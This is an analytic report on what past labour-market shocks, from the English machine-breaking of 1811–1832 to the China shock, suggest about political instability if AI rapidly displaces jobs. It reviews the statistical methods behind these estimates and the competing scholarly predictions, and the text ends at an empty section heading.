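# What Past Labour-Market Shocks Predict About Political Instability During Rapid AI Automation

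## Labour-market shocks, political instability and how they are measured

A labour-market shock is a fast fall in demand for some group's work. New machines, foreign competition, a deep slump or a change in government policy can all cause one. Displacement means losing a job, or most of its pay, because machines or people abroad now do the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause displacement on a large scale within a few years, in offices as well as factories. Predictions of how that would affect politics have to start from earlier shocks, because there is little other evidence.

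Some past labour-market shocks led to riots, some to gains for populist parties, and some to almost nothing. Much of the recent evidence rests on one statistical method, which compares places that a shock hit hard with places that it mostly spared. The limits of that method largely determine what we can learn about AI from past shocks.

### How a shock differs from a recession

The definition covers a recession if it is deep enough, as in the mass unemployment of the early 1930s. In an ordinary recession, output falls, most industries and regions lose some jobs, and employers are hiring again within a few years. Automation and import competition instead tend to eliminate jobs in particular towns or occupations. Those jobs often never come back, but the economy as a whole may grow throughout because cheaper goods and better machines make other people richer.

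The best-studied recent case is the China shock, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports and the job losses it caused. The surge was steepest from 2001 to about 2010. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, according to *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020). The American economy grew every year from 2002 to 2007, but over the same period the places that competed most directly with Chinese factories lost jobs and tax revenue, their house values fell, and more of their residents drew government benefits.

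The boundary is blurry, since a recession can close a plant that imports had already weakened. It may still matter for politics, because a town that has lost its main employer for good is in a different position from one waiting for the recovery. Autor and colleagues cite earlier work by Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi, who found that voting in the US Congress becomes more polarised after financial crises, but only temporarily.

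### What counts as instability

In this report, instability covers unrest, sharp electoral shifts to populist parties, and institutional breakdown. Unrest means collective action outside elections, from strikes and demonstrations to riots and arson. A populist party presents politics as a conflict between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Radical-right parties add nativism, the belief that the country belongs to its native-born group and that outsiders threaten it. Institutional breakdown is the failure or overthrow of a constitutional order, as in Germany in 1933.

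There is little reason to expect political instability to escalate along a single scale, from grumbling to marches, riots and then revolution. A riot needs a few hundred people in one place on one night. A five-point swing in a national election needs hundreds of thousands or millions of voters, most of whom would never riot. The fall of a constitution can depend on a handful of generals, judges and party leaders, and on whether they think they can get away with it.

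The form that discontent takes also depends on which outlets people have. Most of the English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s could not vote. Where people can vote, a populist landslide may coincide with little unrest because people have voted instead of rioting. A finding that imports shifted votes by two points is therefore weak evidence about the risk of arson, and even weaker evidence about the risk of coups.

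Officials count votes everywhere, but a riot enters the data only if a newspaper or a magistrate recorded it, and political breakdowns are so rare that each case has many competing explanations. Even two measures of the same election can give different results. Autor and colleagues found that districts facing more Chinese competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, though the net effect on the Republican vote share was small and in some years negative.

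### Measuring exposure

Exposure is how strongly a place or occupation stands to be hit by a shock, judged from the work done there beforehand. For a town facing import competition, the standard formula is:

**exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the town's jobs × the national change in import penetration in that industry)**

Import penetration is roughly the share of a country's spending on an industry's goods that goes to imports. The American studies measure the change in import penetration as the growth in imports from China divided by total national spending on those goods at the start of the period.

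Two invented towns, Alderby and Brackton, each have 10,000 jobs, a fifth of them in manufacturing. Alderby makes furniture, while Brackton mostly processes food.

| Industry | Share of jobs, Alderby | Share of jobs, Brackton | National rise in import penetration (points) | Contribution, Alderby | Contribution, Brackton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10% | 2% | 8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Machinery | 4% | 6% | 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
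| Food processing | 6% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Services and other work | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | | | **0.91** | **0.34** |

Alderby's exposure is 0.91 points and Brackton's is 0.34, a realistic gap of 0.57 points. Autor and colleagues report an average rise of 0.71 points across American local labour markets between 2002 and 2010, and a gap of 0.49 points between congressional districts at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

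The same formula can be used for shocks other than trade. For robots, the national change in robots per thousand workers replaces the national change in import penetration. For AI, occupations may be a better unit than industries. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park, 2026) lists a precedent, a study by Bisbee and Rosendorff that built its measure of trade shocks from occupations.

The measure estimates how much imports should have affected a town, given its mix of industries. Nobody has counted the jobs that imports actually destroyed in Alderby. The measure also depends on how much manufacturing a town has. A resort with no factories would score zero, but it would also differ from Alderby in many other ways, so careful studies hold the manufacturing share constant and compare towns like these two, which differ in what they make.

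### Instrumental variables

Suppose Alderby then swings further towards a populist party than Brackton does. Imports may be the reason. But American furniture makers may have been failing anyway, because of old equipment or bad management, and Chinese goods may have filled the gap. In that case the industry's decline led to the imports, and the correlation between imports and votes doesn't show that imports caused the swing.

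In an ideal experiment, researchers would choose at random which Chinese industries became more productive, then track what happened in the American towns that made the same goods. In place of random assignment, they use an instrumental variable, which changes a town's exposure to Chinese competition but affects its politics in no other way. They first use the instrument to predict each town's exposure, then relate the change in votes to the predicted exposure alone. This excludes the part of exposure that might have had domestic causes.

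Autor and colleagues' instrument for the China shock is Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sales rise in Denmark and Japan in the same years as in the United States, the cause probably lies in China and has little to do with how a particular American factory is managed. They also use each town's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case employers had already begun cutting jobs in anticipation of Chinese competition.

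This filter's weak point is that it may not remove the effects of changes that happened in all the rich countries at once. A new technology that cut factory jobs in Germany, Japan and America together could look like an effect of trade.

### The trouble with industry shares

Economists call the exposure formula a shift-share measure because it weights national shifts by local shares. Instruments of this form are often called Bartik instruments, after Timothy Bartik. The main worry is that the shares may reflect other differences between towns. Towns that make furniture may have older residents, fewer graduates and a different religious or union history than towns that process food, and they may have been drifting to the right before imports rose.

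The shares also pick up every other shock to the same industries. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, call such shares "generic" and note that the leading American studies of Chinese imports and of industrial robots use nearly the same ones. If robots spread through furniture-making in the years when imports rose, Alderby was exposed to both shocks, and researchers cannot tell from its votes which one mattered.

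Two groups of economists have disagreed about the original study of the China shock, published in 2013 by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, which dealt with jobs, not votes. In *Bartik Instruments*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) argue that a typical study of this kind is valid only if places with different shares of jobs in each industry, such as towns with many furniture jobs and towns with few, would have followed parallel paths without the shock. They test the China study in their *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments* (2020). Of its 397 industries, five carried about half the weight in the result. Four of the five made computers, telephone equipment or audio and video goods, where technical change could easily have been the real shock. For several of the five, places with many such jobs were already on a different path before imports surged. When they combined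 the same industry shares in other ways, the estimated effect ranged from half the original figure to more than three times it.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) reply in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* that local industry shares need not be random if the shifts are as good as random. If chance decides which of several hundred industries China comes to dominate, the peculiarities of furniture towns and toy towns should roughly cancel out. They found the China study defensible on those terms, with a correction. The original estimate was that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points. But manufacturing as a whole declined faster after 2000, when imports also grew faster, and the estimate fell to 0.27 points once they allowed for that. Reassuringly, the later imports did not predict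 job losses two decades earlier.

Chinese competition very probably eliminated jobs in American factory towns, but reasonable choices of method can halve the estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that an earlier version of their opponents' paper included a specification with finer industry controls, in which the effect shrank to a sixth and was no longer statistically significant.

The usual formulas can also make margins of error too small, because they treat towns with the same industry as independent pieces of evidence, even though two furniture towns a thousand miles apart tend to rise and fall together. Borusyak and colleagues report simulations by Adão, Kolesár and Morales, who assigned regions made-up shocks that had no effect. A test that should have given a false positive 5 per cent of the time did so in as many as 55 per cent of cases.

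Political scientists have been slower than economists to take these problems into account. Park surveyed 35 articles in political science journals and found that only a few both argued for their assumptions and tested them. Park also re-analysed a well-known study by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, which had linked Chinese imports to nationalist voting in 15 European countries, and reported that the result was no longer statistically significant under the corrected procedure. That study had only 14 broad industries to work with, which makes it hard to rely on the assumption that shocks fell on industries at random. Park's draft is unfinished (the author died in December 2025), and it uses reconstructed data for 2001 to 2007, only part of the period the original study covered. Park presents the re-analysis as a lesson in procedure and does not say that Colantone and Stanig were wrong. It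 is still a good reason to distrust any single estimate of how many votes a shock has moved.

### From towns to a whole country

Studies of this kind compare one town with another, so even a flawless one misses whatever happened to both. For AI, this omission may matter more than everything above.

Suppose the populist vote rises by 6 points in Alderby and by 4 in Brackton. The study reports the difference, 2 points. It would report the same difference if the vote had risen by 1 point in Alderby and fallen by 1 in Brackton, or risen by 20 and 18. If these two towns were the whole country, the national change would be 5 points in the first case, zero in the second and 19 in the third. A researcher who estimated the national change by multiplying the effect per point of exposure by the average exposure would get about 2.2 points in all three cases.

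Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, by the economist Benjamin Moll, set it out in one line, which carries over to votes:

**change in a town's vote = α + β × (the town's own exposure) + γ × (average exposure in the country)**

The last term is the same for every town, so it is absorbed into the constant, and comparing towns estimates only β. The effect of the shock on the whole country is β + γ for each point of average exposure, and γ can be positive or negative. Moll's leading example is the claim in the 2013 China study that import competition explains a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. That figure comes from scaling up a comparison between regions, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

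In an example from *Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019), the government subsidises production in one region, and workers can move freely between regions but their total number is fixed. With a hundred regions, the subsidised one might gain 99 workers while each of the others loses one. Comparing the regions would then show a large gain from the subsidy, even though national employment had not changed.

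Chodorow-Reich traces the gap between local and national effects to three sources, and each has a political counterpart. First, the shock may also affect the places used for comparison, as when laid-off workers move there or residents there see the closures on television. Second, effects too small to notice in any one town can add up to a large effect across hundreds of towns. Third, some responses occur only when the shock is national, such as the central bank cutting interest rates, parliament funding aid for people who lost out, or someone founding a new party.

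Economists can sometimes use theory to predict the direction of these spillovers, which makes a local estimate an upper or lower bound on the national effect. This is much harder for votes, and harder still for riots. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) offers a statistical method for estimating local and national effects together, but applies it to government spending and stock-market wealth.

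The China shock left most of the United States at work, paying taxes and able to take in people who moved. AI could reach accountants, programmers and call-centre staff in every city within the same few years. Few unaffected places would then be left for comparison, and γ, the part of the effect that town-by-town studies leave out, might be most of the total. Its sign is unknown. People with nowhere better to go might be angrier, and easier to organise across a whole country. But a government that can ignore one failing town may have to respond if every town is failing. Comparisons between whole countries, such as those of the 1930s, include the national response, but they cover a few dozen countries at most, and those countries differed in much besides unemployment.

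## Four predictions about mass job loss from AI

People who disagree about the politics of AI are often picturing different events. One has in mind a slow fall in graduate hiring, another the end of most office work. A single imagined case makes their predictions easier to compare: **in a rich democracy, AI removes 5 per cent of all jobs within three years. Most of them are office jobs in large cities, and output grows throughout.**

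Suppose the country has 30 million jobs and 1.5 million unemployed people, and another 1.5 million people lose their jobs. If half of them soon find other work, the unemployment rate rises by about 2.4 points, from just under 5 per cent to just over 7. That is higher than the 6 per cent that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect in America in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, but well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned of within five years. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in Free Systems by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, cites both forecasts.

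### Fast, concentrated job loss destabilises politics

Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, economists at the University of Zurich, study the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. From that episode Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, draw a general warning about fast job losses concentrated in particular regions. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

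1. A labour-saving machine raises output, but its owners take the gain and labour's share of income falls. Unrest can therefore break out in a growing economy.
2. When the machine spreads quickly through one kind of work, many people in the same area lose their main income together.
3. They can respond with what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit or voice. They leave for other work, or they stay and protest.
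4. If there is no other work within reach, and the machine creates no better jobs for the people it replaces, more of them choose voice.

Caprettini and Voth think recent automation has rarely met these conditions. It has come gradually, affected small groups such as telephone operators and secretaries, and often raised demand for skilled workers. Unrest over technological unemployment has been rare so far, but they say "such tranquility is not inevitable".

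Autor and colleagues apply similar reasoning to elections. When job losses are concentrated in particular industries and places, people can easily see what happened, and the losses become a political issue. Tax revenue also falls and benefit claims rise, so groups compete harder for public money and turn to politicians they think will take their side. Hardship may also strengthen people's attachment to a racial or national group, which politicians can exploit. Autor and colleagues can't fully separate these mechanisms, and they call their evidence strong but not definitive.

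On this view, the imagined case looks dangerous because the losses are fast. The hardest-hit cities should see sharp swings away from moderate parties, with unrest where displaced workers cannot find comparable work. A diverse city might move towards the radical right and the populist left at once if different groups turn to different parties.

The doubtful step is exit, whether to another job or another place. A large city usually has more alternative work than a farming parish, but moving away may not help if AI reaches every city at once.

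### Culture, parties and leaders matter more

Yotam Margalit, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that economic shocks can swing elections but do not explain most support for populists. Margalit distinguishes between outcome significance and explanatory significance. Suppose a populist party rises from 27 to 30 per cent of the vote, job loss accounts for the whole rise, and the extra three points put the party in first place. Job loss then has high outcome significance because it decided who won, but low explanatory significance because it accounts for only three of the party's 30 points.

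Margalit looks for that source in slower social changes: mass higher education, urbanisation, growing ethnic diversity and the liberal values that came with them. Many older, less educated and more conservative voters feel they have lost standing. Margalit thinks voters' worries about immigration have little to do with jobs or wages, and that discontent with cultural change can itself make people gloomier about the economy. *Economic causes of populism* describes the 2008 financial crisis as more of a trigger than a root cause. Margalit doubts that welfare spending and retraining would do much to reduce populism's appeal, though they may be good policies.

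Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, thinks the disagreement is partly about which question to ask. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik 2020) distinguishes the level of the populist vote from changes in it. Culture changes slowly, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden rise. This distinction matters here because the imagined case is about a change. In the example above, job loss explains a tenth of the party's vote but all of its growth.

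In *The Backlash Against the Silent Revolution*, a chapter of their 2019 book *Cultural Backlash*, Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that a slow change can have sudden effects if it crosses a threshold. Generations raised in peace and prosperity hold more liberal views on sex, religion and nationality than their grandparents did. As these generations replace older ones, people with traditional values go from a majority to a minority. Past a tipping point, they feel like strangers in their own country, and populist leaders can direct their resentment at immigrants or liberal elites.

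If Norris and Inglehart are right, job loss in the imagined case would fall on people unlikely to support the radical right, because displaced office workers in big cities are disproportionately graduates, who tend to be socially liberal. But they also argue, in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties*, that economic insecurity makes people unite behind strong leaders and reject outsiders, and that decades of growth whose gains went to the top have made less educated people less secure. An AI boom whose profits went mostly to shareholders could continue that pattern.

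Rodrik also questions whether economic and cultural causes are competing explanations. Job loss can make people want protection from imports and sharpen their sense of "us" and "them". Parties may change their programmes in response, and a party that is losing the argument over inequality may stir up cultural conflict to distract voters. A vote won this way would look purely cultural in a survey.

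Vanderbilt political scientist Larry Bartels emphasises the role of politicians in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). He argues that European democracies have always had a large reservoir of populist sentiment, and that what varies is how well political entrepreneurs exploit it and how badly mainstream parties fail. He applies this argument to Hungary in *Larry Bartels Says Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), an interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast. In 2010, after a corruption scandal had wrecked the governing party, voters turned to what looked like a conventional conservative opposition under Viktor Orbán. The electoral system turned 53 per cent of the vote into two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán used that majority to change the constitution, reshape the courts and put pressure on the media. In Bartels's account, voters had not asked for authoritarian government, although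 many later accepted it.

In the imagined case, these scholars' premises imply that the governing party would probably lose some votes. Whether a populist party gains them depends on whether a capable one exists and whether the mainstream opposition is credible. Whether institutions break down depends on what the winners do in office. The number of jobs lost would be a poor guide to these outcomes, so two countries with identical losses could end up with very different politics.

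### The government's response decides the outcome

Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) traces modern market society to early nineteenth-century England. Manufacturers who had invested in factories increasingly resisted government control over their supplies and sales, and economic liberalism gave them a justification. Polanyi argues that an unregulated labour market does so much damage that people eventually demand protection from it. The damage depends on whether change comes faster than people can adjust, and governments can influence the pace. That demand may lead to factory laws and social insurance, or to much worse outcomes.

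Rodrik tells a similar story about the years between the world wars, drawing on the political scientist Jeffry Frieden. Governments committed to the gold standard, which fixed the value of currencies in gold, put international obligations ahead of social reform and national identity. Communists and socialists took up social reform, and fascists took up national identity. Rodrik argues in his 2016 essay *The Politics of Anger* that mainstream politicians who offer no remedy for insecurity leave room for demagogues. He expected the backlash of the 2010s to stop short of interwar extremes, partly because the slump was milder and partly because rich democracies now have unemployment insurance, pensions and family benefits.

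A government can also make the damage worse through austerity, meaning spending cuts or tax rises to reduce its deficit. Cuts take income and services from people who have just lost their wages, and make the government plainly responsible for a loss that voters might have blamed on the market.

Voth partly shares this view. An earlier policy brief by Caprettini and Voth (2018), also titled *Rage against the machines*, recommends alternative work or a guaranteed minimum income to reduce the harm from new technology. Voth told the American Economic Association that societies should let technology make them more productive while ensuring that "people don't lose out too much".

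The prediction for the imagined case therefore depends on how the government responds. Output is growing, so the country can afford to give money or services to people who lose from the change. If the government provides this compensation quickly, most displaced workers can keep their homes while they look for work, and politics stays fairly calm. But well-paid office workers pay a lot of income tax, so unless the government taxes the new profits, its revenue falls just as benefit claims rise. It may then cut spending, which would make unrest and populist voting more likely.

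This prediction is hard to test because governments don't choose their responses in isolation. Hall argues that the powerful rarely grant major social settlements before people demand them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, under pressure from strikes, the populist politician Huey Long and a mass movement for old-age pensions. If governments mostly compensate people after trouble starts, generous policy may be a result of instability as well as a protection against it.

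### AI breaks the comparison

Some scholars doubt that earlier shocks are much of a guide to AI, but they disagree about whether AI is safer or more dangerous.

Voth has studied the Swing riots but is relatively reassuring about AI. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) reports Voth's remarks to the Swiss newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*. Voth says organised resistance needs large job losses, which have not occurred, and "perhaps they never will". It also needs people with strong common interests at the same time and in the same place. Threshers in neighbouring parishes had the same skills, employers and grievances, whereas the graphic designers, lawyers and journalists threatened by AI have much less in common. Voth asks what an office worker at the reinsurer Swiss Re shares with a skilled programmer who can retrain to write instructions for AI models.

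Voth's prediction would be much hardship and little organised unrest. Because the scenario assumes large job losses, it has to rest on how different the losers are from one another. This is the exit-and-voice argument again, with more exit and weaker voice. The argument is more persuasive about riots and strikes than about elections, because a lawyer and a call-centre manager can vote for the same party without meeting. Lone attacks do not need an organisation either, and someone has already thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

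Hall expects more trouble, for nearly the opposite reason. Most people suffer together in a recession, but in what Hall calls jobless prosperity, people lose work while the economy booms and investors get richer, so voters are angry at being shut out. Hall sees the Industrial Revolution as the closest parallel and the China shock as a much smaller one. Hall thinks the financial elite's losses during the Depression helped make the New Deal possible, but the winners from AI would have taken no such losses. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that people out of work would find it very hard to trust that anyone would take care of them.

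The anger could also spread well beyond those who lose their jobs. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. Someone with a secure job may react when a neighbour is made redundant or a daughter can't find her first job. Hall tentatively forecasts a backlash that begins among knowledge workers on the urban left and grows in ways that are hard to predict. It would bring demands for bans on AI in some sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation, far heavier taxes and action against the largest AI companies.

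Hall thinks this backlash has not begun, and will begin only when unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Hall calls the two-point figure arbitrary and speculative. It is based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the American president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise could have reversed the 2024 result. Hall acknowledges that those estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as growth fell.

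The threshold of two points of the vote also doesn't show when ordinary dissatisfaction with a government turns into a populist revolt. A swing of that size can change the winner of a close election but not of a lopsided one. The threshold still gives a rough test, which the imagined country would meet if a little over two-fifths of its displaced workers were unemployed at the same time and voters also blamed AI.

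### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can help answer:

1. Did machines cause the machine breaking in England, or were they a convenient target for people angry about wages, food prices and poor relief?
2. Since 1900, has mass unemployment regularly led to protest and the fall of democracies, or only where leaders and institutions had already made them vulnerable?
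3. How far have import competition and robots moved votes, and towards which parties?
4. How much of the whole populist vote does job loss explain, as opposed to the last few points that decide an election?
5. Do people respond to lost income itself, or to falling behind others and losing status? Hall's forecast of anger during a boom depends on the second.
6. Whom do displaced people blame? A government, a foreign country and an AI company would each be a target for different parties.
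7. Does income support reduce unrest, and do spending cuts increase it?
8. Do retraining, help for workers displaced by trade and aid to declining regions change people's politics, or is Margalit right to expect little from them?
9. Who would lose work to AI, how quickly and where, and would they have enough in common to act together?

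## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832 English workers twice destroyed machines on a large scale, first in the textile districts and then in the farming counties of the south and east. Historians disagree about how far the machines caused the unrest. Caprettini and Voth's 2018 policy brief quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who thought others had "greatly exaggerated" the role of workers' fear of being replaced in both episodes. That doubt is reasonable for some of the textile workers, but there is good evidence that machines did cause riots among the farm labourers, even if it is hard to say how many.

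### The Luddites

In March 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking stocking frames, the hand-operated machines on which they made hosiery. They acted in the name of Ned Ludd. According to an essay from the History Cooperative, the name comes from Ned Ludham, supposedly a Leicester apprentice who hit a frame with a hammer after his master reprimanded him.

The knitters objected to employers who cut rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut and sewn cloth. They weren't resisting a new invention, since the stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rate. In 1812 the Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who sheared woollen cloth smooth, attacked shearing frames because the machines did their job with fewer people. In Lancashire, crowds attacked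 mills that used steam-powered looms.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm's 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers* described much of this as collective bargaining by riot. An ordinary strike was hard to organise because unions were illegal and the knitters worked in scattered cottages. Breaking frames put pressure on an employer and stopped other workers from undercutting the protest. Randall's *Engines of Mischief* quotes a letter to a Mr Lewis that fits this reading quite well. Its writers wanted better pay for the people who worked his machinery, particularly the shearing frames, and threatened to burn every place that had any. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* makes a similar case for rural protest, where machine breaking went back to the late seventeenth century. Protesters mostly objected to what machines did to work and social relations, not to invention itself.

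That distinction matters less for predicting unrest than it may seem, because a cropper who would have accepted the shearing frame in return for a decent wage still had a reason to break it if he could not get that wage.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the Luddite districts, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. The Frame-Breaking Act of 1812 made breaking a frame punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for Luddite offences, including the murder of a mill owner. Letters and trial records show what the Luddites wanted, but not whether places with more machines had more unrest. Caprettini and Voth made that comparison for the farm labourers.

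### Threshing and winter work

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Before machines, labourers threshed in barns with flails, which kept them employed for much of the winter, when farms had little other work. According to Caprettini and Voth, threshing supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. They cite a Canterbury landowner who recalled a parish with 23 barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could expect threshing work until May.

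Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and the machines spread quickly only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one about tenfold, though the water-driven figure comes from only three machines. Farmers ran the machines with horses, women and boys, not with the men who had lost their threshing work.

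In a survey for the Poor Law commissioners in the early 1830s, unemployment among labourers was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer across the 574 parishes with usable figures. An appendix to the December 2019 version of the paper by Caprettini and Voth shows that each recorded threshing machine widened this gap by about two points. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment. The two-point rise understates the damage because it leaves out men who kept some work at lower pay.

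The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Labourers burned barns and ricks, sent letters signed by a fictitious Captain Swing, and drove out the officials who ran poor relief. More than 3,000 incidents occurred across 45 counties, most of them by the following spring. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

The weather was also bad, the harvest was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, where the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

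### Counting machines and riots

Because nobody kept a register of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine". Advertisements for the sale or lease of a farm listed its equipment, so they show whether it had a threshing machine. In July 1829, for example, the *Sherborne Mercury* advertised a farm with a machine at Ashprington in Devon. The search produced 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Caprettini and Voth added machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys, and took their data on riots from a database that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers.

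This gave them 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. At least one riot took place in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one. To allow for other differences they estimated:

**riots in a parish = β × (machines recorded there) + the effects of other characteristics of the parish**

The other characteristics include population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distance from Elham, the Kent village where the riots started. The ordinary estimate of β is 0.39, or 0.35 when only parishes in the same broad region are compared. The average parish had 0.31 riots, so one recorded machine is associated with more than a doubling of that number.

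Parishes with threshing machines had more unrest of other kinds as well as more attacks on the machines. In the December 2019 version, Caprettini and Voth split the estimate of 0.35 into about 0.09 for attacks on threshing machines and about 0.27 for other incidents, mainly arson and threatening letters, so three-quarters of the extra unrest had some other target. This is the best single piece of evidence against the view that machines were only a pretext. If they had been, parishes with machines should have had more attacks on machines but no more trouble of other kinds. However, a crowd that had gathered to break a machine could easily go on to burn a rick.

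A correlation like this could understate or overstate the effect of machines on unrest. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected violence, which would hide part of the effect. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many idle labourers that he set them to dig with spades instead of using a plough. Another factor, such as large commercial farms with poor labour relations, may have encouraged both machines and riots, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

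### Heavy soil as an instrument

To deal with this, Caprettini and Voth used an instrumental variable, the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil, which they took from a modern geological map. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Early machines were profitable only for wheat. Oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand.
2. British clay held water and was hard to work, so farmers preferred to sow wheat on lighter soil.
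3. Parishes on heavy soil therefore had less reason to buy machines, whatever the mood of their labourers.

Parishes with heavy soil and those with light soil were similar in population density, share of farm workers, spending on poor relief and amount of unrest before 1830. The similarity in earlier unrest is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newspapers yielded only 610 arson attacks and 69 attacks on machines from 1758 to 1829. With so few incidents across nearly 10,000 parishes, a modest difference between the two kinds of soil would have been hard to detect.

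With other characteristics held constant, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives the instrumental estimate, about 6.4 riots per machine. Comparing parishes within regions gives about 6.6.

The first estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 3 to 9.5 by the usual calculation. Neighbouring parishes tend to have similar soil and similar riots, and allowing for this over distances of up to 100 kilometres widens the range to between about 0.4 and 12. A stricter comparison, between parishes in the same county, lowers the estimate to 4.4. The result remains statistically significant in each case. Caprettini and Voth calculate that it would lose significance only if about three-quarters of soil's effect on riots came through something other than machines.

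### Why the two estimates differ

The instrumental estimate is more than sixteen times the ordinary one. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to machines missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, each of which must have had at least one. Only 36 of those parishes, or 11 per cent, had an advertisement that mentioned one. Most of the parishes counted as having no machine may simply have had no farm for sale.

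A rough calculation, which is not in the article, shows how much this could explain. Suppose the records list one machine in nine everywhere, and that each machine, recorded or not, added 0.7 riots. The records list a machine in 5.3 per cent of parishes, so nearly half of all parishes would have had one.

- **The ordinary comparison finds too little.** Nearly half of the parishes "without" machines had one too, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.7 riots to about 0.39.
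- **The soil comparison finds too much.** Soil changes the number of real machines by nine times as much as the number of recorded ones. Dividing by the recorded difference turns 0.7 into about 6.3.

Those figures nearly match the published ones. Missing records could therefore explain the whole gap. If so, the effect of a real machine would be closer to one riot than to six.

But the one-in-nine figure comes only from parishes where someone attacked a machine, and nearly half of all parishes seems a high rate of adoption for a sample that includes pastoral Wales. The instrumental estimate also implies that machines caused more riots than took place. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, and 0.062 × 6.4 is 0.40 riots per parish, but the actual average was 0.31. The stricter county comparison gives 0.27, which is possible but implies that few of the riots would have happened without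 machines.

Measurement error probably explains most, but not all, of the gap between the estimates of 0.4 and 6.4. Farmers' fear of unrest would also widen the gap, as would any effect of wheat land on riots that did not involve machines. Both estimates indicate that machines made riots more likely, but neither is a usable forecast of how many riots a new machine causes.

### Exit and voice in practice

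To test whether the chance to leave for work elsewhere reduced unrest, Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham and London. They also divided them by how much common land had been enclosed as private property. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, so those who had lost access depended more on wages.

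The detailed figures below come from the Caprettini and Voth version of December 2019. Each range covers estimates with and without regional comparisons.

| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine |
|---|---|
| Far from a manufacturing centre | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Near a manufacturing centre | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Much land enclosed | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Little land enclosed | 0.16 to 0.22 |

Near the manufacturing centres, the effect was between a third and two-fifths as large as it was farther away. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the sample and the figures are therefore ordinary correlations. "Near" also covers anywhere within 74 kilometres, a walk of two or three days, and a labourer who moved that far risked being sent back to his home parish if he needed poor relief. The study does not measure whether anyone left. Farm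 wages were already higher near the northern towns, partly because farmers had to compete with the mills, so labourers there may have stayed and been less desperate.

The timing of the unrest also suggests that the state of the labour market mattered as much as the machines. Caprettini and Voth found no link between machines and unrest in the 1800s or 1810s, but they found one in the 1820s, and it was stronger in 1830. For most of the earlier period, the wars against Napoleon had taken men out of the villages, so machines could fill a shortage of labour. After 1815 the soldiers came home, and the same machines took work from men who had no other. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested.

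### How the riots spread

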